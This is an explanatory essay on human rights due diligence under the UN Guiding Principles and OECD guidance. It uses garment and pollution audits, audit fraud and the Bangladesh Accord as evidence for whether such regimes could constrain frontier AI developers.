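# Would Human Rights Due Diligence Constrain Frontier AI Developers?

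## What is human rights due diligence, and what would count as constraining an AI developer?

Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding out how its business harms or might harm people, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on it. These people include the company's staff, its suppliers' workers, its customers and the communities near its sites. The process comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a non-binding standard of 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Companies in clothing, mining and technology have worked with it since, and parts of it are now law in Europe, including in a European Union directive on the largest companies. Whether it could change what the developers of the most capable AI systems do is a newer question, and depends first on what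 the process obliges a company to do.

### Where the Guiding Principles came from

Companies spread their production across borders quickly in the 1990s, which drew public attention to conditions abroad. An early UN attempt at a standard, the draft Norms on Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises, would have made international law bind companies directly, with human rights duties as broad as those states accept when they ratify treaties. *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011), the final report to which the principles are annexed, describes a "deeply divisive debate" over the draft between business and advocacy groups, with little support from governments. The UN Commission on Human Rights declined to act on the draft. In 2005 it instead created a post for a special representative, who would start by clarifying existing standards, and the political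 scientist John Ruggie took the job.

Ruggie's three-part framework, which the Human Rights Council welcomed unanimously in 2008, gives states and companies different roles. States have an existing duty under international law to protect people from abuse by companies, through legislation, regulation and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with any harm in which they are involved. This responsibility is an expectation and creates no new legal obligation, but it applies even where the local government does not enforce its own laws. A company also cannot offset a failure in one place with good works in another. States and companies share the third part, remedy. States must give victims access to courts or other effective procedures, and companies must help to repair the harm they do.

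By January 2011 Ruggie had held 47 international consultations, and ten companies had tried out the due diligence provisions internally. The trial tested whether the provisions were workable, not whether workers or communities ended up better off.

The Guiding Principles leave open how far states should go in making the process compulsory. States should consider a "smart mix" of voluntary and mandatory measures, and should require due diligence, where appropriate, from companies that they own or heavily support. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer, in *Human Rights Due Diligence in the U.N. Guiding Principles*, concludes that the text neither demands nor forbids due diligence laws. Many states have since legislated. The OECD's *Mapping social and environmental due diligence legislation* covers 21 legal measures in 11 jurisdictions. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and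 Development, is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries.)

### The process, step by step

Take a clothing brand that designs shirts in Europe, owns no factories and buys from sixty suppliers in South Asia.

The brand first has to **identify** the harm its business does or could do. If sixty suppliers are too many to study in equal depth, it should find the areas of greatest risk and start there. It should consult the workers themselves, allowing for language and other barriers, and turn to independent experts or local rights advocates only if it cannot. Under the United Nations text, a company should assess its impacts before major decisions, such as entering a market or launching a product, and again at intervals afterwards. Suppose the brand finds that sewing staff in one factory work until midnight in the weeks before each delivery, and that managers in another keep a fire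 exit locked.

If the brand cannot deal with both at once, severity decides the order. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be undone. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN human rights office's guide to the principles, says that a harm can be severe on any one of these alone, and that compensation makes a harm reversible only to the extent that money can restore people to where they were. The overtime is happening now and may affect more people, but back pay and shorter hours would repair much of the harm. Nobody has yet died behind the locked door, but a death could not be undone, so the door comes first. An ordinary corporate risk register might reverse that order, because it would give more weight to probability and would count the damage to the company. Human rights due diligence assesses the risk to people,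 and probability is secondary.

**Act.** The brand then has to address what it found. This is hard in a large company because, as the United Nations guide points out, the staff who assess harm often work separately from the staff whose decisions produce it. The brand's sustainability team learns about the midnight shifts, but its buying team causes them by changing designs late and holding the supplier to the old deadline and price. Adding a paragraph to the supplier code of conduct would not remove that cause, so the brand has to give someone the authority and budget to change how the buyers work.

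**Track.** Next the brand checks whether the change worked, using figures and the views of the people affected. Figures alone can mislead. A drop in reported safety breaches may mean that the factory is safer, but it may also mean that workers no longer trust the reporting system or that managers have frightened them out of using it.

**Report.** A company whose business carries a risk of severe harm should report publicly and formally, with enough information for an outsider to judge whether its response was adequate. It need not publish every problem it finds, and it may withhold information for legitimate reasons of commercial confidentiality, so an outsider reading the brand's annual report might never learn about the locked door.

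**Remedy.** Where the brand has caused or contributed to harm, it should help to put it right. Remedy can be an apology, compensation, restored conditions or a guarantee that the harm will stop. One way for workers to seek redress is a grievance mechanism, a complaints procedure that the brand may run itself or with others. It should not block access to the courts or undercut a trade union. The Guiding Principles treat remedy as a separate duty alongside due diligence, although most later accounts combine the two.

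The OECD's own version, in guidance from 2018, has six steps: the four above, from identifying to reporting, with one added at each end. A company begins by building responsible conduct into its policies and management systems, and finishes by providing remedy or cooperating in it. The guidance covers the environment, bribery and consumer interests as well as human rights. Companies rank problems by both severity and likelihood, though severity still matters more for human rights. The guidance explicitly states that due diligence may help a company decide not to go ahead with a project, but only "in some limited cases" and as a last resort, because the risk is too high or because attempts to reduce it have failed.

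### Cause, contribution and direct linkage

A company's responsibilities depend on how it is involved in a harm. The Guiding Principles distinguish three forms of involvement. The examples below are cases from the UN guide, adapted to the clothing brand.

| Form of involvement | Example | What the brand must do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | The brand exposes staff in its own warehouse to hazardous conditions without safety equipment | Stop, and provide remedy |
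| Contributing to harm | The brand changes an order at the last minute, keeps the deadline and the price, and so pushes the supplier into breaking labour standards | Stop its own part, use its leverage to reduce what remains, and help to provide remedy |
| Direct linkage to harm | A supplier breaks its contract and sends embroidery out to children working at home | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm; no duty to provide remedy |

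Leverage is a company's power to change someone else's wrongful conduct. The brand's leverage depends on factors such as the share of the factory's output it buys, the terms of the contract and its ability to promise future orders. A brand that buys most of a factory's shirts can probably get the door unlocked quickly, while one that buys two percent may first have to build leverage, for instance by joining with the factory's other customers. If that fails, the brand should consider leaving, after weighing how that would affect the workers. It may stay for a time if the supplier is crucial, meaning that the brand needs the product and has no reasonable alternative source. But the graver the abuse, the sooner it needs to see change, and for as long as it stays it should be able to show continuing efforts and accept the legal, financial or reputational consequences.

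The line between contribution and direct linkage therefore matters a great deal to a victim, because a company has a duty to repair harm only if it caused or contributed to it. A brand contributes to the harm from a midnight shift if its late changes led to the shift, but is only directly linked to that harm if the factory owner took on too many orders. The company makes this judgment first, since under the United Nations guide's interpretation the duty applies where the company recognises that it caused or contributed to the harm. If the people affected disagree, the OECD expects the company to cooperate in good faith with legitimate procedures for settling the dispute, but this helps only where such a procedure exists.

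### From shirts to AI models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as writing, programming or analysing images, and other companies can build it into their own products. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable of these models. Like the clothing brand, they have an upstream side, which is everything that goes into the product: chips, electricity, training data, and the people who label data and rate answers. Their downstream side, the sale and use of the product, is far more varied than a shirt's, because the same model may be used in a school, a call centre or a police department. The OECD has already adapted its six steps to this industry in voluntary guidance, published in February 2026 according to G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD*.

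The Guiding Principles cover downstream harms, since a company's business relationships include those who receive its products, but how much they require there is less certain. In one of the UN guide's examples of direct linkage, medical institutions use a company's scanning product to screen for female foetuses, and the company may not have contributed to the harm. By analogy, a developer whose customer misuses a model might only have to use its leverage, without having to compensate anyone. But the guide also says a company contributes to harm when it gives internet users' data to a government that uses it to prosecute dissidents. A developer chooses its model's capabilities and safeguards, so a victim could argue that it contributed to the harm from a particular misuse, and the guide's examples, which date from 2012, do not settle whether that is right.

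### Four signs of constraint

A due diligence regime, whether voluntary or legal, constrains an AI developer if at least one of these things happens because of it:

- the developer delays or drops a release;
- the developer changes the design of a model or product;
- the developer refuses a customer;
- a harmed person receives compensation.

Each sign corresponds to something the process is supposed to produce. The first two would result from acting on an assessment made before launch. The third is leverage used to its fullest extent, and the fourth is remedy. They are not equally likely. The OECD treats abandoning a project as a last resort, so a regime that worked exactly as intended would probably produce many design changes and few cancelled releases.

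The words "because of it" matter most. Developers postpone releases for many reasons, including unfinished work, a shortage of computing power and a rival's timetable, so a delay that would have happened anyway is not evidence that the regime constrained them. Good evidence of cause includes a regulator's order, a court judgment, an internal record of the decision, or a difference in conduct between companies that a law covers and similar ones that it does not. A company's own statement that due diligence "informed" a launch is much weaker evidence.

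The test can miss deterrence, because a developer that never starts a product for fear of the rules leaves little evidence of that decision. It also sets a lower bar than the Guiding Principles, whose stated aim is "tangible results for affected individuals and communities". A customer turned away by one developer may then buy from another, so the regime can constrain a developer without protecting anyone.

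### Why counting policies does not work

The alternative to constraint is symbolic compliance, in which a company's policies and reports satisfy a rule on paper but leave its conduct unchanged. This need not involve lying. The clothing brand could publish an accurate code of conduct, train its suppliers in it and report the number of people trained, while its buyers kept changing orders a week before delivery.

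Policies are the easiest part of the process to observe, but companies report them much more often than they report steps to prevent or remedy harm. The OECD (2026) examined public disclosures by the world's 10,000 largest listed companies and found that 69% had a public commitment on at least one issue of responsible conduct, such as forced labour, corruption or greenhouse gas emissions. The average company reported 45% of the practices the OECD looked for on policies and management systems, but only around 20% of those on prevention, mitigation or remedy. About half of the companies reported social or environmental criteria for choosing suppliers, but just 7% reported building their social policy for the supply chain into the way they buy, which is the change that would have ended the midnight shifts. Only 17% reported a formal grievance mechanism for human rights, and 10% committed to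 providing remedy.

The same gap is starker in the clothing industry. In a 2023 benchmark of large companies that the OECD cites, 93% of apparel companies placed contractual expectations about human rights or gender equality on their suppliers, but only 27% disclosed evidence of purchasing practices that would help suppliers meet them. Counting contract clauses would have given nearly all of these companies the same rating. Investors' tools often use this kind of measure. In an earlier OECD study, 68% of the metrics that rating firms used for environmental, social and governance performance measured inputs, such as whether a policy exists.

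These figures, too, depend on what companies choose to publish. The OECD calls its indicators a partial measure and offers more than one explanation for the gap. Companies may write policies first and act later, in which case the gap should narrow with time. Some may be doing more than they report, since describing a specific abuse in the supply chain invites lawsuits and bad publicity. Only 6% of the companies disclosed the results of monitoring their suppliers, but some of the other 94% may well have monitored them without disclosing the results. Neither a published policy nor a lack of disclosure is therefore good evidence of whether a company has changed its conduct.

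## Do audits find the abuses they are meant to find?

Brands usually use social audits to check working conditions at their suppliers, such as whether a supplier keeps its fire exits unlocked. These are private inspections that the buyer or the supplier pays for. They spread in the 1990s, after campaigners and reporters exposed child labour and sweatshops in Western brands' supply chains, and they now account for much of companies' spending on due diligence. *Crisis of Confidence* (Coca, 2022), an investigation of auditing in China, cites an estimate that audits take up to 80% of a typical ethical sourcing budget.

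### How an audit works

The brand first chooses a standard. It may use its own code of conduct or require a certificate such as SA8000, which the American organisation Social Accountability International created in 1997. Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits Not People* (2020) describes SA8000 as the standard with the toughest reputation in the garment sector. SA8000 covers safety, health and wages, and factories are expected to pay a living wage within two years of their first certification. For a factory manager, the certificate almost guaranteed orders.

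The brand or the factory then hires an auditing firm. One auditor or a small team spends between half a day and a few days on site, inspecting the building, reading payroll and time records, and interviewing workers. The factory may know the exact date of the visit, a window of some weeks, or nothing. Afterwards the auditor lists the violations and proposes corrections. Under a certification scheme, the factory gets time to make the corrections, and the certificate then lasts six months to three years. The audit report normally belongs to whoever paid for it. Workers at the factory often never see it, as Canning (2025) points out in *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, a report for the campaign group Partners for Dignity and Rights.

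Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) cites an academic study of one large supplier to 70 brands, where a single audit cost only $645 to $3,700. A former brand representative told the organisation that auditors had a day or two to cover everything from environmental controls to wages, and would probably see only what management brought them. An auditing expert described a much more thorough investigation of an Asian manufacturer, which took 100 staff days, included interviews away from the factory, and uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. Brands seldom order such thorough investigations. In a 2020 survey of 250 fashion brands, only 10% reported that their audits included off-site interviews with workers.

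Auditors also have little power once they are inside a factory. *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime* (LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne, 2017) compares them with state inspectors, who in many countries can fine a factory or prosecute its owner. A private auditor cannot make the owner open a locked door or drawer, and cannot protect a worker who speaks up. State inspectors have more formal power, though they may be corrupt.

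### How a factory deceives an auditor

The simplest way for a supplier to deceive auditors is to keep a second set of books for them. Renaud Anjoran, a supply chain consultant who has worked in Chinese manufacturing since 2005, told Coca that suppliers did this, and that many also had an official factory for visitors but did half or more of their manufacturing elsewhere. An auditor could detect the hidden production by comparing the number of machines with the number of shirts shipped, but checking capacity is not part of the job. A clean report on the official factory is therefore not evidence about conditions at a subcontractor.

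Managers coach workers too. They may warn that after a bad audit the factory will lose its orders and the workers will lose their jobs. This is sometimes true, so even workers with a grievance have a reason to lie. One auditor in Myanmar and Thailand got around rehearsed answers about overtime by asking workers whether they had been to the pagoda on Sunday. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that factories can hire consultants who forge records, coach staff, and make sure that blocked exits are cleared and certain doors are unlocked during the visit.

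Children and teenagers are harder to disguise, so factories hide them from auditors. Starting in 2016, the investigative non-profit Transparentem interviewed hundreds of garment workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, always away from the workplace and without the employer's knowledge. Its report *Hidden Harm* (2021) draws on what some of them said about audits at nearly 20 factories and spinning mills. At almost every site in India and Myanmar, workers described managers hiding adolescents on the premises or ordering them to stay away during audits. Many of these adolescents were old enough to work legally, but not in the jobs they had. Indian law bars people aged 14 to 17 from night shifts, overtime and more than six hours' work a day, and the young workers reported night shifts and excessive hours. Some employers or recruiters had also altered birth dates on identity documents or obtained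 false medical records of age.

The interviews cannot show how common audit deception is. Investigators did not ask everyone a standard set of questions about audits, the subject often came up by chance, and some workers had not seen the deception that their colleagues described. Three manufacturing groups in India and one factory each in Malaysia and Myanmar denied the findings. Still, a separate 2016 survey that Transparentem cites also found signs of deception. Of the workers surveyed at 18 garment factories in Myanmar, 20% said that someone had told them to hide children during inspections.

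### How often the information is false

The best-known estimate comes from Sarosh Kuruvilla and colleagues at Cornell University, who obtained the records of 40,458 factory audits from 2011 to 2017. About 45% of the audits rested on falsified or unreliable information, they wrote in The Conversation. The records came from a leading auditing company whose name the researchers agreed to withhold, according to the Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers' plight 'worse than ever'*.

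The 45% is the share of audits that rested on unreliable information, not the share of auditors who lied or of factories that were abusive. The researchers' public summary gives no rule for deciding when information was unreliable. It does report that the unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, as one would expect if factories were faking time sheets and payrolls. In one case, the same firm audited the same supplier more than once in the same period and reached very different judgments. If the label depends on what somebody at the auditing company noticed, the 45% leaves out the most skilful deceptions, and the true share is higher.

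The 45% average also mostly reflects audits in two countries. China and India supplied 31,652 of the audits, and more than half of those were unreliable. For the overall share to be 45%, at most about 27% of the other 8,806 audits can have been unreliable, so the average overstates the problem for a brand that buys from elsewhere. The Toronto Star reports a share of 41% for clothing factories alone.

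Kuruvilla's later book suggests that the audit scores brands rely on did not predict how well a supplier complied with the buyer's code, as Riles (2021) notes in *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?*, a review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### What audits do catch

Defenders of auditing can point to abuses it has uncovered. Kate Larsen, a supply chain consultant, told Coca that good audits had found and remedied many cases of forced labour and exploitation. During one of Larsen's own unannounced audits, in southern China, the team found about 100 Uyghurs among 5,000 workers and concluded that they had arrived through a state labour transfer scheme. But Larsen also thought that perhaps 80% of audits are done badly. LeBaron and colleagues, who strongly criticise the industry, acknowledge that some studies find limited improvements under certain conditions,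 though unevenly across issues.

That unevenness arises because some faults are easy to check. Even on a hurried visit, an auditor can see a missing fire extinguisher, count the toilets or compare a wage slip with the legal minimum. One auditor whom Human Rights Watch interviewed listed violations involving toilets, working hours and wages at a plastics factory in India, and another recorded more than twenty findings in one day at a factory in Myanmar.

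Harassment leaves no such trace. The auditing firm ELEVATE surveyed workers alongside its audits, and in Bangladesh 30% of workers said they had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. Over the same period, 0.18% of its audits there reported inhumane treatment, a category that includes sexual harassment. In India the figures were 28% of workers and 0.8% of audits. The comparison is rough, since one figure counts workers and the other counts audits, and one bad supervisor can affect a whole production line. But no plausible adjustment closes a gap that wide, and ELEVATE itself accepts that social audits are not designed to detect forced labour or harassment.

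The defence therefore holds for a locked fire exit, unless someone unlocks it for the audit, but not for a supervisor who gropes the sewing staff or a pregnant worker whose contract ends before the auditor arrives.

### When the audited party pays

Audit reports sometimes omit abuses that auditors found. The auditor with more than twenty findings in Myanmar sent them to a supervisor, who returned the report with nine and explained that the brand wanted the factory to pass. Another auditor discovered that a factory in Thailand was giving workers pregnancy tests, and the lead auditor said to put that in an email and keep it out of the report. In both cases the client was a brand, so having the buyer pay does not guarantee candour, because a brand that needs a factory's goods may not want to learn about conditions there.

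Several of the 20 current and former auditors whom Human Rights Watch interviewed nevertheless thought the pressure was worse when the supplier hired the auditor. The owner of one auditing firm said that suppliers called around to ask whether an auditor was strict or flexible, and hinted that a flexible one could get 50 or 100 more audits. These accounts are anonymous, and dissatisfied auditors may have been more willing to talk than satisfied ones.

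Studies with larger samples reached similar conclusions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015) analysed nearly 17,000 audits and found fewer reported violations when the supplier paid for the audit. Auditors also reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, when they had less training or experience, and when the whole team was male. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) found that one clothing brand's own staff recorded more violations than outside auditors did. These findings do not prove that supplier payment causes auditors to report fewer violations, because factories that pay for their own audits may differ from those that do not.

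A laboratory experiment helps separate the possible causes. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés had participants play auditors and firms, and varied whether the firm paid the auditor and whether it also chose the auditor. Auditors were more lenient when the firm had both chosen and paid them, but not when it had only paid them. The leniency was greatest when the signs pointed to bad practices. The lenient auditors had not come to think better of the firm, and seem instead to have been returning a favour. If this holds for real factories, suppliers could keep paying for audits as long as someone else chose the auditor. The question of who chooses the auditor also arises for the audits that EU law requires of large online platforms, and would arise for any AI developer free to choose its own.

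### Two certified disasters

The Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi made clothes mainly for KiK, a German discount retailer. In August 2012 it received an SA8000 certificate from RINA, an Italian company that began in ship classification and gained its SA8000 accreditation in 2001, according to Coca. RINA had used a local subcontractor for the inspection. On 11 September, about three weeks after the certification, a fire killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

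Audits are supposed to catch locked exits. Either the inspectors missed this one, or the factory unlocked the doors for the visit and locked them again afterwards.

Neither the anti-terrorism court in Karachi nor the regional court in Dortmund ruled on whether RINA should have issued the certificate. In September 2020 the Karachi court sentenced two men to death for starting the fire as part of an extortion scheme. Arson does not explain why so many people could not leave the building. In Germany, a survivor and three bereaved relatives sued KiK in March 2015. KiK agreed to pay about $5 million in compensation in September 2016, while the case was pending. The Dortmund court dismissed the claim in January 2019 because the time limit under Pakistani law had passed.

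The Brumadinho disaster in Brazil followed an engineering inspection rather than a social audit, but the commercial arrangement was similar. The mining company Vale needed an outside firm to declare that the dam holding back waste at its Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine was stable. It hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection group that also sells social audits. The subsidiary declared the dam stable in September 2018. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people.

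Deception by the client is a weaker explanation here than in Karachi. Emails obtained by Brazilian investigators show that, months before the declaration, a TÜV SÜD engineer worried that the dam would not pass and that Vale would press for a signature anyway. In January 2020 prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide, and both companies with environmental crimes. In February 2021 Vale settled with the state of Minas Gerais and other public authorities for 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion). Victims' relatives and the municipality also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, where the company denied liability. By the end of 2024 neither the criminal case nor the Munich suit had produced a judgment on the declaration.

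A social auditor who signs off a dangerous site risks less than one might expect. Canning notes that courts can hold financial auditors liable for negligence but have yet to set a clear precedent for social auditors.

Two disasters cannot show how often certificates are wrong, because certified factories that did not burn are rarely written about. The best test of what happens when audited companies lose influence over their auditors comes from pollution control.

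### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

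With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to different rules for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it negotiates | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checking | Almost none | Engineers from independent colleges repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
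| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, accurate auditors earn more |

To check the ordinary audits, the researchers also sent the same engineers to a sample of those plants. About 56% of the engineers' readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85% as within it, so 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. The auditors tended to invent readings just under the limit, presumably because these attract less attention than very low ones. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

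Under the reformed rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the drop did not come simply from better auditors moving to the reformed plants.

About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, a standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30, so a fifth of one is substantial. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

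Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and mostly from reductions in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It rarely closed a plant or cut off its utilities for slightly exceeding a limit, but it usually threatened or took such steps when a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave only the dirtiest plants a strong reason to pollute less.

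The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the results, because every reformed plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also thought that the changes depended on one another. Higher pay without checks, for instance, would just mean paying auditors more for the same false reports. Two years of data also cannot rule out that plants or auditors would eventually have corrupted the engineers who did the checking.

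Applying the result to clothing factories is even harder. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later, and if the two readings differ widely, somebody has probably cheated. No instrument can check whether a supervisor threatens people. Social auditors could be assigned at random and paid centrally, and repeat visits could test wage records and fire exits, but auditors can be paid a bonus for accuracy only if there is a true answer to compare with theirs.

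The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. A social auditor usually reports to a brand, which can withdraw its orders or help to pay for repairs but often does neither. Binding agreements such as the Bangladesh Accord try to make brands act. Without one, brands may do little even about an undisputed finding. When Transparentem found signs of forced labour at eight Malaysian garment factories, where migrant workers had paid heavily for their jobs, it contacted 46 brands that bought from them. According to Human Rights Watch, 34 agreed to work on a remedy, and eight contributed money towards repaying the workers.

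## When has outside inspection made workplaces safer?

The Bangladesh Accord was a response to the collapse of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building on the edge of Dhaka that housed several garment factories and a shopping centre. Cracks appeared in its walls on 23 April 2013. People who worked in the building fled, but the garment workers had to go back in. The next day the whole building collapsed, and at least 1,134 people died.

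Three weeks later two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, met with clothing brands and agreed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding contract. It began with 43 brands from 13 countries, as IndustriALL recounts in *Thirteen years on* (2026). By 2018 about 220 companies had joined, most of them European. Several American retailers refused to sign and set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Target and Gap. Each programme had a five-year term.

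### How the Accord worked

Engineers inspected the factories that supplied Accord brands for fire, electrical and structural hazards. Each factory's owner and buyers then drew up a list of repairs with deadlines. The Accord published the inspection report and the list, and its engineers came back to check the work. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) puts the budget at $11 million a year, enough for about 94 specialist engineers and their support staff. Brands each paid up to $500,000 a year, depending on how much clothing they bought from Bangladesh. The engineers therefore did not depend on any one factory or brand for their next job. The auditors in the Gujarat experiment were similarly paid from a central pool.

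A factory that refused to make repairs lost all its Accord customers at once, and could requalify only after 18 months. A brand that broke its commitments faced arbitration, a private hearing whose outcome binds both sides. One of those commitments was to negotiate terms that let suppliers afford the repairs.

The Alliance also had factories inspected and cut off those that fell behind, but its members had not bound themselves in the same way. A 2023 report from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quoted by Peoples Dispatch, calls the Alliance a voluntary agreement that neither obliged members to make repairs nor required independent inspections. However, the Stern Center's earlier research brief, *Bangladesh Factory Safety* (2017), describes independent inspections under both programmes.

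### Most hazards fixed, few factories finished

By March 2018 the Accord had found 131,953 hazards in 1,621 factories, or about 81 per factory. Anner counts 97,235 of them, 74%, as repaired and verified. A month later the Accord's deputy director put the figure at 85% (Epatko, 2018, *5 years after the world's largest garment factory collapse*). The higher figure probably includes repairs that factories had reported but engineers had not yet checked, which are often counted separately in the programme's statistics. The engineers had also ordered the temporary evacuation of 50 factories whose buildings might have collapsed. Anner reports 96 excluded factories and Epatko reports 109.

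The Accord did best on locked exits, a hazard that the certifiers of the Karachi factory either missed or never saw. In 2013, 97% of its factories had lockable or collapsible gates across their escape routes. By March 2018, 96.5% of factories had dealt with the problem. More expensive work went slowly, and 823 factories still lacked fire detection and alarm systems that met the code, while 286 had not correctly carried out their plans for limiting the weight on each floor.

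The Stern Center's count makes the programmes look much worse. In March 2017, after almost four years, only 79 of the 2,256 factories in the Accord and the Alliance (3.5%) had finished all their repairs and passed a final inspection. Both programmes reported at the time that about 75% of hazards had been dealt with. Both figures can be true because a factory that has fixed 80 of its 81 hazards counts as unfinished, whether the last one is a missing label or a weak column. The Stern Center also included only the seven Accord factories that the Accord's website listed as complete, although 58 had repaired everything from their first inspection.

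Neither figure is a good measure of danger, since one counts all hazards equally and the other leaves out any progress short of completion. But the repairs were delayed, and structural repairs, the kind that might have saved Rana Plaza, were furthest behind. The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council took over the Accord's work in Bangladesh in 2020. Its *Monthly Report June 2025* (2025) shows that 646 of 1,875 factories, still only about a third, had completed all the repairs from their first inspection by that month. New factories join all the time, so the share would never reach 100% even if every owner kept to schedule.

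Workers noticed a difference. In LSE Business Review, Sarah Ashwin, Naila Kabeer and Rachel Alexander describe a survey of 1,500 garment workers, whom interviewers met at home, away from their managers. In factories under either programme, 96% said they felt safe, and 90% said they could refuse to enter a building that seemed unsafe, a choice the workers at Rana Plaza did not have. It is harder to say how many deaths the inspections prevented, because the factories outside the programmes are mostly smaller ones that would have been more dangerous anyway.

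### Who paid for the repairs

A typical factory needed an estimated $250,000 to $350,000 of work. The Accord required brands to negotiate affordable terms but set no amount that a brand had to pay, and the Stern Center concluded that neither programme firmly obliged brands to fund anything.

The LSE researchers also interviewed 152 factory managers, and none reported receiving a loan or other help with safety improvements. One manager said the buyers' answer was always "it is your problem, not mine". Ineke Zeldenrust of the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group that had signed the Accord as a witness, disputed this in a reply. By October 2018 brands and suppliers had signed 1,645 finance plans, but only 127 factories had requested help. Alexander answered that some suppliers had not asked in writing, to avoid damaging relations with their buyers, and that others had found the loans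 too expensive or the paperwork impossible. Both accounts may well be accurate. A supplier that depends on a brand's orders has reason to sign a form saying it needs no money, and the Accord had no better way of finding out whether it did.

Meanwhile, Anner found that the price buyers paid for Bangladeshi trousers exported to the United States fell by 13% after Rana Plaza, and that cotton prices and exchange rates did not explain the fall. Anner's survey of 223 factories found that buyers had also shortened delivery times, from about 93 days to 86. The Accord could make brands take fire safety seriously without changing the buying practices that lead to midnight shifts.

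### From the Accord to the International Accord

Resentment over costs helped to turn factory owners and the government against the Accord. The Bangladesh High Court threatened to close its office in Dhaka. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, the Accord agreed in a memorandum not to exclude any factory during a handover period without the consent of a unit run by the owners' association. In June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council took over the Accord's inspections, which gave factory owners a share in governing the inspectorate alongside brands and unions.

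The brands' commitments remained binding. Since 2021 they have been part of a new contract, the International Accord, which also covers Pakistan and which the parties renewed in 2023. In September 2026 the International Accord announced that a record 300 brands had signed. The framework renews automatically for another three years, but the separate agreement for Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026. In April brands and unions were still preparing to negotiate its renewal, and IndustriALL worried that some brands would use the talks to weaken it.

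The latest results resemble those of 2018. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories and 156,325 hazards as of 30 June 2026. Engineers had verified 81% of the hazards as corrected. In 2023 IndustriALL gave a rate of 91%, but the programme has since changed how it calculates the rate, so the drop does not show that factories have become less safe. Inspections now take place every four to five months instead of every eight. For boilers, which the programme added later, engineers had verified repairs for only 13% of the hazards they found, though factories said that 73% were done or ready to check.

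A dispute over complaints shows the owners' new influence most clearly. Workers could already report safety problems to the council, and in November 2025 it planned to accept complaints about wages, contracts and union rights as well. A week before the start, the owners' association told its members not to respond to any such complaint, as The Financial Express reported in *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025). By February 2026 the plan was on hold.

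### A randomised trial of safety committees

The figures so far compare factories with their own past, and Bangladesh was changing in many other ways after 2013. The best evidence that pressure from buyers itself improves safety comes from an experiment with the Alliance. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers, a rule that owners had fiercely opposed and the state barely enforced. For *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, Boudreau (2021) worked with the Alliance to enforce this rule in 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. Forty-one factories, chosen at random, started at once, and the other 43 started about 11 months later. For six months the Alliance made the first group report on their committees' activities and followed up with emails, phone calls and visits.

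Compliance with the law rose by 0.20 standard deviations relative to the factories still waiting. Most of the gain came from requirements that took effort, such as assessing the factory's risks, rather than easy ones such as keeping a list of committee members. An index of safety rose by 0.14 standard deviations, mainly because the factories did better in an independent spot check. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by about 15%.

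These effects were modest, and the suppliers remained some way from full compliance. But the improvements seem to have cost them little. Boudreau found no evidence of lower wages, employment or productivity, and could rule out a fall in productivity of more than about 4%. This is some evidence against the argument that safety rules price poor countries out of the market, though safety committees cost much less than equipment such as sprinkler systems.

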